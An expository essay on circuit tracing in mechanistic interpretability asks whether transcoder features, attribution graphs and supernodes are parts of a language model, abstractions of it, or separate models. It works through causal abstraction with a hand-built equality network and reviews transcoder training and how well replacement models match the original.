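# Replacement models, transcoders and supernodes: parts of a neural network, abstractions of it, or separate models?

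## Replacement models and the three things they could be

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. Because the network is hard to read, researchers train new, more readable components to imitate some of its layers, put them in place of those layers, and trace how the new components affect one another on a given prompt. The resulting hybrid is a replacement model, and the network it imitates is the original model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describe in a joint account how several other groups have since reproduced it.

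What we can learn about the original model from such an explanation depends on how the two are related. The new components may pick out parts the original model already has. They may be a simplified account of the original that still gets its causes and effects right. Or they may form a separate model that happens to give similar answers. Someone who wants to know whether a model plans ahead, for example, can conclude a good deal in the first two cases but rather little in the last.

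### Tokens, layers and neurons

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that token and the earlier ones, and brings in a mix of their contents in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately.

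Both sublayers add their output to the vector they receive. If x is the vector at one position after the attention step, the next layer receives x + MLP(x). So at any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the sublayers have added since, which researchers call the residual stream. They say a component reads a direction from the stream when it takes the stream's dot product with a fixed vector, and writes to the stream when it adds a multiple of a fixed vector.

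A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. In the simplest design, it reads one direction of its input, applies a function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and writes an output vector scaled by the result. The neurons' contributions add up to the layer's output, apart from a constant. This made neurons seem natural units for an explanation, and early work in the field used them. But many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One much-cited neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

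The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Take two features f1 and f2, each either 0 or 1, and a layer that can store only one number, h = f1 − f2. A decoder can estimate f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and the decoder misses both. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one in ten thousand. A linear decoder never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Similarly, three features fit into two dimensions with directions 120 degrees apart. Recovery is exact when only one is active, but when all three are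 equally active they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no features.

However, neurons can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap, and a rotation separates them without loss.

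Neurons may also be less mixed than researchers used to think. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the token "John" in both cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of another open model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. Even so, the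 case for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis is weaker now than when circuit tracing was developed.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features do lie along overlapping directions, a researcher can try to recover them by training a small extra network. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from somewhere in the model, converts it into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero, and rebuilds x from the list. Each entry in the list is called a feature. Its encoder vector determines how active it is on a given input, and the autoencoder adds its decoder vector to the output in proportion to that activity. Training reduces the squared distance between x and the rebuilt x, with a penalty on activity that keeps most features at zero. The autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network but doesn't show how the network computed them.

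A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder but a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP layer, and training reduces the squared distance between its output and MLP(x). The result is an MLP that approximates the original layer, with far more units but few of them active at a time. Others had proposed the idea, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They preferred transcoders because autoencoders make it hard to trace a model's computation through an MLP layer. Suppose a feature before the layer marks Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it activates a feature after the layer. The experiment does not show whether an English surname would have done the same, because the influence passes through all the neurons in between and their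 nonlinearities, and it changes with the input.

Transcoders make the sum simple. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is the activity of i on this input multiplied by the dot product of i's decoder vector and j's encoder vector. The activity changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends and can be read off the weights. However, a transcoder replaces the original MLP in the chain between two features, whereas an autoencoder leaves it in place. As Shi and colleagues point out, the fixed factor is therefore a property of the transcoder, and holds for the original model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP. Nobody has a bound on how much the approximation error affects the computed contributions.

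Transcoders and sparse autoencoders perform similarly on the usual measures. Dunefsky and colleagues blindly rated 50 random features of each kind from a mid-sized model and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable, a difference too small to rank the methods. They also found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, found transcoders worse on this trade-off at all six layers they compared. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

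*Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows a sharper comparison because it uses a network built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder trained on this network reached an error 3.8 times lower than an autoencoder did, and the average cosine similarity between the transcoder's vectors and the true ones was 52.6% higher. So a transcoder can find something close to a network's actual parts. But this network already had the sparse form that a transcoder has by design, which ordinary MLPs are not guaranteed to have.

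### What Ameisen and colleagues call their method

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by replacing the outputs of every MLP layer with those of a cross-layer transcoder and keeping the attention layers. Each transcoder feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, they then build a local replacement model, which holds the attention patterns fixed and adds the transcoder's errors back as constants, so that it reproduces the original model's activations exactly. An attribution graph shows how this local model's features affect one another and the output.

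The paper describes the relation between this construction and the original model in three ways. The discussion section lists "decomposition into components" as the first of four steps for reverse engineering a network, and names the cross-layer transcoder as that decomposition. The related work section likens the replacement model to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, and to proxy models, which are readable stand-ins for an opaque system. The introduction warns that the replacement model "may use different mechanisms from" the original.

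These are consistent if read as an aim, a comparison and a caveat, but they also give three different answers to what an attribution graph is a graph of. Cammarata, who thinks the field took a wrong turn, describes the whole family of methods in the third way, as training a second model to approximate the network and studying that model instead.

### Parts and levels

Parts and abstractions are easy to confuse because both are described in terms of "levels". The cogs, spring and spindle inside an old wall clock are parts of it, and they sit at a lower compositional level than the clock does. Someone who never opens the case can still say that the hour hand turns at one-twelfth the speed of the minute hand. This describes the same clock at a higher level of abstraction, leaving out the number of teeth, the metal and the spring. The ratio is not a part of the clock, but the statement is true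 and useful to anyone who wants to set the clock.

In *Levels*, the philosopher of science Carl Craver proposes that when people speak of levels, we should ask what kinds of item they are sorting and what puts two items at different levels. For compositional levels, which Craver calls levels of mechanisms, the items are things and what they do, and the lower item is a working component of the higher one. For levels of abstraction, the items are descriptions, and the higher one leaves out more. In *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024) warn of a considerable danger of equivocating between levels of mechanisms and the other notions. Interpretability research adds another sense of "abstract", in which a feature stands for an abstract concept such as harmful requests. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this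 sense in a footnote. Standing for an abstract concept does not make a feature an abstract description of the network, and the feature may be as low-level a unit as one for the letter D.

A mechanism can have parts that aren't working components. The maker's name on a clock's dial is part of the clock, but the clock keeps time without it. Craver's account of what makes a part a working component is mutual manipulability. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, the component must be part of the whole, and it must be possible to change each by manipulating the other. For example, jamming a cog stops the clock's hands, and winding the clock turns the cog. Baumgartner and Casini object that the second condition is impossible to meet as stated, because an ideal intervention has to change one variable independently of the other, and nobody can do that when one contains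 the other. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, accepts a version of the objection and looks for other empirical criteria. The dispute is about what being a component consists in, and two-way experiments can presumably still count as evidence that something is a component.

### Three statuses and their tests

Here, a decomposition is a description whose units are parts of the original model and together make up the whole. Neurons meet both conditions. So do the components produced by parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into components that must sum to the original weights. This requirement is weak by itself, because any matrix can be split into a sum in endless ways. The more recent of these methods therefore also requires, as Shi and colleagues report, that one can remove any combination of the components marked as unimportant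 for an input without harm. In a four-layer language model, they met this requirement only in part, and a deliberate search still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

Transcoder features do not add up to the MLP output. The difference is the reconstruction error, which the attribution graph shows as error nodes. Adding this error makes the sum exact for any transcoder, good or bad, because the error is defined as the difference. The local replacement model's exact match with the original model is therefore not evidence that its features are parts of that model.

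Whether the features exist in the original is harder to settle, because their vectors belong to a second set of weights that researchers trained afterwards. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the original's residual stream, but so does every vector of the right length, so something must distinguish the feature's direction from the rest. To test for mutual manipulability, a researcher can change the prompt and watch the feature's activity change, and can add the feature's decoder vector to the original's activations and watch the output change. But the transcoder computed the activity, and the added vector came from outside the original. The experiments show that the original is sensitive to the direction, but they leave open whether the feature is part of the original, which mutual manipulability requires.

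How much this counts against features depends on how strictly one defines a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a strict view, from Stuart Glennan, that it should in principle be possible to remove a part from the mechanism and study it elsewhere. On a looser view, a part is whatever makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon. A feature might meet the looser standard but would struggle to meet the stricter one. Neurons meet both, and there is growing evidence that they are also usable units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons.

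An abstraction describes the same model with fewer distinctions, and its units need not exist as separate pieces. It succeeds if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. An intervention sets some internal quantity to a chosen value to see what changes downstream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires interventions on the high-level description to produce the same causal effects as interventions on the low-level system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) counts a model as an abstraction of another if it ignores some of the other's distinctions in a causally consistent way. The one-twelfth rule does this for the clock. If you push the minute hand round once, the hour hand moves by one hour, as the rule predicts. The rule doesn't cover what happens if somebody files a tooth off a cog, but it only has to be right at its own level of detail.

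A separate model only has to match the original's outputs. Some modern clocks, for example, drive each hand with its own motor. Such a clock will show the same time as the old one all day, but pushing its minute hand won't move its hour hand. The usual measure of a replacement model is how often its most likely next token matches the original's. A good score is compatible with all three statuses, so it can't distinguish them. An intervention or an unusual input on which the two models diverge can show that the replacement is merely a separate model.

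Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the extent to which the replacement model works by the same mechanism as the original. They measure it by making corresponding perturbations in both models and comparing the effects. They argue that this is needed because even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a function that differs from the original's on other inputs. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Perturbations had fairly similar effects in the two models one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4), and the discrepancies then compounded over the following layers. This agreement is well short of identity, but it is more than one would expect of two unrelated mechanisms.

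Passing one of the three tests does not guarantee passing the others. The full list of a model's neurons and weights passes as a decomposition but simplifies nothing, while the one-twelfth rule is a sound abstraction of the clock but not a part of it. A replacement model can even do badly at matching outputs and tolerably at predicting interventions. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer research model agreed with it on only about half of the test prompts, yet the graphs mostly predicted the direction of a perturbation's effects. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on six levels, likewise do not assume that each level implies the next. They separate functional substitution (swapping in the stand-in preserves behaviour) from mechanistic faithfulness (the account predicts counterfactuals it was not fitted to).

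Some explanations also mix the kinds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines an explanation of a network as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's own computation, together with a mapping from each state of the circuit to the high-level value it represents. The test for parts applies to the circuit, and the test for abstractions applies to the mapping.

Circuit tracing also mixes the three, so a single verdict on the whole method may be the wrong goal. A feature is a candidate part. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to execution traces rather than general algorithms, so a graph is at most an accurate account of one run. A supernode, a group of features that a researcher treats as one unit in the graph, looks more like a candidate abstraction, since grouping is meant to ignore differences that don't matter on the prompt.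 If the transcoder has split one thing in the original model into three features, their total corresponds to that thing, but the individual features need not correspond to anything. Three features can also each be real but form a poor abstraction, because they affect later computation differently and a prediction that treats them as one unit is wrong.

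## A small equality network whose abstraction is exact

When researchers call a simple description an abstraction of a trained network, the match is usually imperfect, and it is hard to say how much that matters. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard give a network where the match is perfect and can be checked by hand. They chose the network's weights to solve one small task instead of training it.

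The network receives two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. For (1,0,0,1) the answer is yes, because both pairs are unequal. For (1,0,1,1) it is no, because only the second pair is equal. Psychologists use versions of this task with shapes or faces to test whether animals and small children can recognise a relation between relations.

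### Two causal models of the same task

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from the values of others. To run the model, one starts from the inputs and applies the rules in order. The obvious solution to the task is a causal model with seven variables. A1 to A4 hold the inputs. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if not, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. Below, I call this high-level model the circuit, only in the sense of a logic circuit.

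The network is also a causal model, with thirteen variables. It has inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output y:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = h1 + h2 and k4 = h3 + h4
- y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)

The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and h3 + h4 is the size of the difference within the second. An output of zero means that the pairs are alike (both equal or both unequal), and a positive output means that they are not. The printed weight matrix omits the minus signs from the 0.99s in its last two places, but the network needs them. Without them, the input (1,0,1,0) gives y = 1.98, when it should give 0 because both pairs are unequal. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) includes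 the minus signs in its larger version of the network, built for three shapes.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, is a hard intervention whose constant comes from another run. The researcher runs the model on a source input, records a variable's value, and sets the variable to that value in a run on a base input.

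To compare the two models, we need a way to translate complete states of the network into states of the circuit, and a way to translate interventions. The circuit is an exact transformation of the network if two procedures give the same circuit state for every intervention that the translation covers. The first is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state. The second is to translate the intervention, apply it to the circuit and run the circuit.

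A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable of the circuit has its own group of network variables, the groups do not overlap, and each group has a map from its values to the values of the circuit's variable. Here each A goes with one input. B1 goes with h1 and h2, B2 with h3 and h4, and the map for each gives 1 if the two neurons have the same value and 0 otherwise. C goes with y, and its map gives 1 if y is zero or less. The groups matter because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exactness alone does not show where in the network each high-level variable is represented.

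### Swapping a pair, and swapping half of one

On the input (1,0,1,1), the first hidden layer is (1,0,0,0) and the second is (1,0,1,0). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network classifies the pairs as unlike. The circuit gives the same answer, with B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0.

A source input that starts with (1,1), such as (1,1,0,0), gives h1 = h2 = 0. If we put these two values into the run on (1,0,1,1), all eight hidden neurons and y become 0, which means that the pairs are alike. The corresponding change in the circuit sets B1 to its value on the source input, which is 1. B2 is already 1, so C changes from 0 to 1. The circuit correctly predicts the effect of the change inside the network.

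This works for every such swap, and four cases are enough to prove it. With inputs of 0 and 1, a pair of hidden neurons always sums to 0 or 1, whichever run it came from. If both sums are 0, y is 0. If both are 1, the second layer passes 0 − 1.98 to ReLU, which outputs 0. If one sum is 1 and the other 0, y is 0.01. The circuit gives the matching answer in each case. For the larger network, Geiger and colleagues used code to check all 81 inputs, 81² swaps from one source and 81³ swaps from two.

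The match can fail if we swap only one neuron of a pair. Suppose the base is again (1,0,1,1) and the source is an input that starts with (0,1), so its h1 and h2 are 0 and 1. The first pair is unequal in both inputs, so B1 is 0 in both, and swapping it in the circuit changes nothing. But swapping h1 alone makes (h1, h2) equal to (0,0) and flips the network's answer to "alike". Swapping h2 alone makes (h1, h2) equal to (1,1). The map then gives B1 = 1 because the neurons have the same value, so the circuit's answer should be "alike", but the network gives 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "unlike".

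A better map would set B1 to 1 only when both neurons are zero, so that the state (1,1) counts as unequal, as it does in the later layers. But no map gives the circuit a counterpart to "set h1 to 0", because the effect of that change depends on the other neuron and the circuit has no variable for a single neuron. The change turns B1 from 0 to 1 when the input starts with (1,0), but leaves it at 0 when the input starts with (0,1).

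Changing a whole pair can also make the network disagree with the circuit if the values are unusual. Suppose we set h1 and h2 to 200 and 0 while the second pair is (1,0). Both pairs are unequal, so the circuit's answer is "alike", but the network outputs 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "unlike". No input of zeros and ones produces a 200, or the pair (1,1). Geiger and colleagues therefore define the maps for hidden neurons only on values that some real input produces, and leave them undefined elsewhere. The abstraction is exact for interchange interventions but is not guaranteed to hold for arbitrary ones. This limit matters for language models, where researchers often test an explanation by pushing a feature well outside its normal range.

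### Grouping, merging values and leaving out a layer

Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any alignment of this kind. Marginalization removes variables and connects what came before them directly to what came after. Variable merge combines a group of variables into one, whose values are the combinations of the old values. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same.

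We need all three operations to get from the network to the circuit. We first remove k1 to k4, so that y depends directly on the first hidden layer. We then combine h1 and h2 into one variable with the values (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which loses no information. Finally, we treat (1,0) and (0,1) as one value, "unequal". Only this last step discards information about which input was larger.

A statement such as "B1 is 1" involves both the relation between levels of mechanisms and the relation between levels of abstraction, which Craver distinguishes. Grouping is a part-whole step, because h1 and h2 are parts of the pair and the pair is part of the network. Merging values is an abstracting step, because it describes the pair's state in less detail without changing the pair. Both relations are also at issue in a supernode, since a researcher groups features into it and gives the group a single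 meaning.

Merging values of a variable is safe only if later computation doesn't depend on the difference between them. Geiger and colleagues give an example of an unsafe merge, using a model in which X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If we merge the two values of X, the simplified model no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3, so it is not an abstraction of the original. A safe merge can improve an explanation. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

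Omitting the layer doesn't make the circuit inexact, but it limits which interventions the circuit can predict. If we set k1 to 0 during the run on (1,0,1,1), y falls from 0.01 to 0 and the answer flips. The circuit can't predict this because it has no variable for k1. An abstraction can therefore leave out an entire layer and still be exact about everything it covers. Cross-layer transcoders also skip steps, but with them we also have to check whether the remaining steps are right.

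*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that even a table of a network's inputs and outputs is an abstraction of it, a causal model with two variables. Any two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs share this abstraction, however differently they work. This is why Geiger and colleagues consider methods such as LIME, which fits a readable model to an opaque model's outputs near a given input, a poor guide to what happens between input and output. We learn little from calling something an abstraction of a network unless we know which intermediate variables it contains and which interventions on them it gets right.

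### Degrees of abstraction

No one expects an exact match in a trained language model. For such cases Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction, which requires choosing a measure of how far the network's translated state is from the high-level model's state, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the results. The most common version is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output.

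With the misprinted weights, which have +0.99 in place of −0.99, y is positive whenever at least one pair is unequal, so the network is wrong on the four of the sixteen inputs where both pairs are unequal. If we choose base and source inputs at random and swap whole pairs, both pairs end up unequal a quarter of the time, so the proposed circuit has an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%. But a different circuit, in which C is 1 only if B1 and B2 are both 1, matches this network every time. A score of 75% might therefore come from a network that carries out the proposed algorithm imperfectly, or from one that carries out another algorithm perfectly.

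The score also depends on the choice of tests. Testing only cases with at least one equal pair would give a score of 100%. If the base and the source are always the same input, the score is just ordinary accuracy on outputs and gives no information about the inside of the network.

The circuit that matches a network most closely is not always the best explanation of it. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that follows the equality circuit except on one pair of unequal inputs, which it treats as equal. A circuit that included this exception would match the network exactly. Yet we may prefer to say that the network checks for equality and gets this pair wrong, because the simpler account is easier to extend to new cases. We can call the behaviour an error only if we judge the network by the simpler circuit, even though that circuit is less accurate.

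### The same system in other variables

In the hand-built network, each high-level variable has its own neurons. This is rare in trained networks. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the equality task, they found no grouping of its neurons that matched the high-level variables. The circuit did fit the network once they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer.

A rotation is an example of a translation, which describes the same system with different variables through a one-to-one map between the complete states of the old and new models. The new model's rules are the old rules rewritten for the new variables. Geiger and colleagues work through a version of the earlier case of two features stored at an angle to the axes of two neurons, using binary inputs and a 20-degree tilt. The input (1,0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34), and reversing the rotation recovers the input exactly.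 An intervention on one new variable usually changes several old ones, so a translation also changes which interventions count as simple.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* describes the goal of sparse autoencoders as finding a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues say that an autoencoder with no reconstruction error would be a translation in this sense, but that in practice the error is never zero, so autoencoders are only approximate transformations. An autoencoder also has more features than the activation vector has dimensions, so even without error, many combinations of feature values decode to the same vector. The map is one-to-one only on combinations that the encoder actually produces, and turning one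 feature up by hand may create a combination that the encoder never produces.

A transcoder is further from being a translation, because it computes the MLP's output by a new rule, whereas a translation rewrites the existing rules. Its features would be a translation only if their values and the original activations determined each other, and if changing a feature had the effect that the original network's rules imply. A small reconstruction error does not guarantee either condition.

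### If every algorithm fits every network

Allowing translations creates a problem because some are very strange. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second logic circuit for the equality task. Its variable D1 checks whether the first pair is equal, and its variable D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1. Yet this circuit can be translated into the original one. In the translation, B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. Setting B1 to 1 then corresponds to fixing D1 at 1 and replacing the rule for D2 with one that uses only the last two inputs. The translation is valid, but most people would hesitate to say that the second circuit compares the results for the two pairs.

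Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If the translation can be any one-to-one map at each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input, and must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm to fit. Roughly, the hidden state still contains the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work out what the algorithm would do and choose a state that makes the network do it. (Their abstractions cover only interventions with values that come from real inputs, as in the equality network.)

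The problem also appears in experiments. With flexible non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on equality networks with random weights. They also tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. With these maps, the proposed algorithm matched randomly initialised models perfectly, although such models cannot do the task. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy on a model with 410 million parameters rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

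Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Philosophers often replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new result is stronger because the translated network meets this requirement.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and agree that, in a thin sense, every network implements every algorithm, since there is always some way of controlling it as the algorithm prescribes. But they argue that not every such fact is explanatory. An explanation should help us predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, we expect the child to manage with arrows too, and we drop the explanation if the child can't. An algorithm that fits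 only through a contrived translation gives us no reason to expect this. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

The experiments partly support this reply. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training. But the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set was not enough to reveal this failure. Accepting the reply also means conceding that passing the test for abstraction does not by itself show that an account is a good explanation. The hand-built network avoids the problem because its groups consist of actual neurons, without any translation.

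Restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose a language model separately tracks whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman and whether the verb should be singular or plural. A map that joins the two directions makes the model appear to use gender to choose "is" or "are". Swapping values along the joint direction has the predicted effect, even though the model never connects gender to verb number in normal use.

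The researchers found a less artificial case in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. They hypothesized that the model has a variable for carrying the one, so that swapping in "no carry" during 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but with a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, the swaps worked. When the researchers removed those two dimensions, however, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The model hardly needed the supposed variable to add. This is strong evidence that it doesn't rely on the variable, but not proof, because, as the researchers acknowledge, other components may have compensated for the loss.

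*Parasite Features* suggests that sparse autoencoders could make the same mistake by merging two such directions into one feature. Transcoders seem vulnerable too, because each feature reads one direction and writes another. Training a transcoder to reproduce the MLP's output rules out arbitrary pairings on familiar inputs. But if two properties usually occur together in the training text, a feature could read the one the MLP ignores and still write the correct output.

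## Completing an acronym: how the layers are swapped and the steps traced

The equality network is small enough to check by hand whether the simple description predicts the effect of a swap, but for a trained language model, researchers first have to build the simpler description and then find out how far it holds. Ameisen and colleagues introduce their procedure with a small example. They gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably had not memorised its acronym. It had to combine the initials of three words in the right order, leaving out the N that was already there, and do so in one step because "DAG" is a single token.

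The simplified graph of this step has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that respond to a word activate features that promote its initial in the right position, such as "say D…" or "say …A". Some of these activate "say DA…" and then "say DAG", which raises the probability of the output. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also contribute. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which their method takes as given and does not explain.

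The researchers named the features themselves, and most boxes in the diagram stand for several features. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. All three have positive effects on the same later features, so the diagram shows them as one supernode.

### Features that write to many layers

The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so the transcoder covers the other 17. Call the vector that enters the MLP at layer k xₖ, and the vector that comes out yₖ. The transcoder first computes how active its features at each layer are, and then builds an estimate ŷₘ of each MLP's output:

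- aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)
- ŷₘ = D₁ₘ a₁ + D₂ₘ a₂ + … + Dₘₘ aₘ

Eₖ is the encoder matrix for layer k, with one row for each feature. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Dₖₘ is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer m. A feature at the first of the 17 layers therefore has 17 decoder vectors, one for each MLP output it helps to estimate, and a feature at the last layer has one. In a per-layer transcoder, only the term Dₘₘ aₘ would remain.

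Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared errors over all layers:

- reconstruction loss = Σₘ ‖ŷₘ − yₘ‖²

The sparsity loss charges for every active feature:

- sparsity loss = λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₖᵢ‖ · aₖᵢ)

Here aₖᵢ is the activity of feature i at layer k, and dₖᵢ is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. The function tanh rises quickly from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one. The loss is therefore close to a count of active features. Without the factor ‖dₖᵢ‖, the transcoder could reduce the loss without changing its output by making activities tiny and decoder vectors huge. The researchers choose λ and c by hand. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction.

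Both losses use activations from the original model, so the transcoder learns to predict each MLP's output on the inputs that model produces. It is never trained on the slightly different inputs it receives once it replaces the MLPs.

### Swapping every MLP at once

When the full replacement model runs with ŷ in place of every MLP output, nothing corrects the errors. An error in an early layer changes the input to all later attention layers and features, so even a small error per layer can lead to a different prediction.

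The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, or about one in 110,000. Its normalised reconstruction error, averaged over the layers, was about 11.5%, and its replacement model matched the original's top token on only 50% of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, the error was higher, at 21.7%, even though the largest transcoder had 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token. The paper's text does not give a replacement match rate for Haiku.

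The 50% figure depends heavily on how Ameisen and colleagues chose the prompts. They took short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removes what they call "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a common word. For the remaining tokens, the original model often gives substantial probability to several candidates, so a small error can change which one ranks first.

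A replacement model's score can depend heavily on which tokens it is tested on. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the tokens in ordinary text are easy, and that a replacement model matches the original on 98% of those and 50% of the rest. It would score about 84% on all tokens but only 50% on the harder ones.

### Match figures from other models

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives real figures for this effect. It uses transcoders to make up the difference between a base model and a reasoning model derived from it, and scores the result at every position in 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's text. The base model with transcoders agreed with the reasoning model on the most likely token at 86% to 91% of positions, depending on how many features were active. The base model alone, with no training to imitate the reasoning model, agreed at 61%. A related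 but different model can therefore reach 61% agreement over all tokens, whereas reaching 50% on selected hard tokens may require a rather close imitation.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the highest published figures in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how the open Qwen-3 models handle an AI agent's stored memories. They used per-layer transcoders for four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. But they tested only 150 prompts, 50 for each of three tasks, so these percentages amount to two to four mismatches. All the prompts followed templates, and the researchers scored only one position, just after a fixed opening that largely determines what can come next. In one task, the model only had to choose between the commands to add, update, delete or do nothing.

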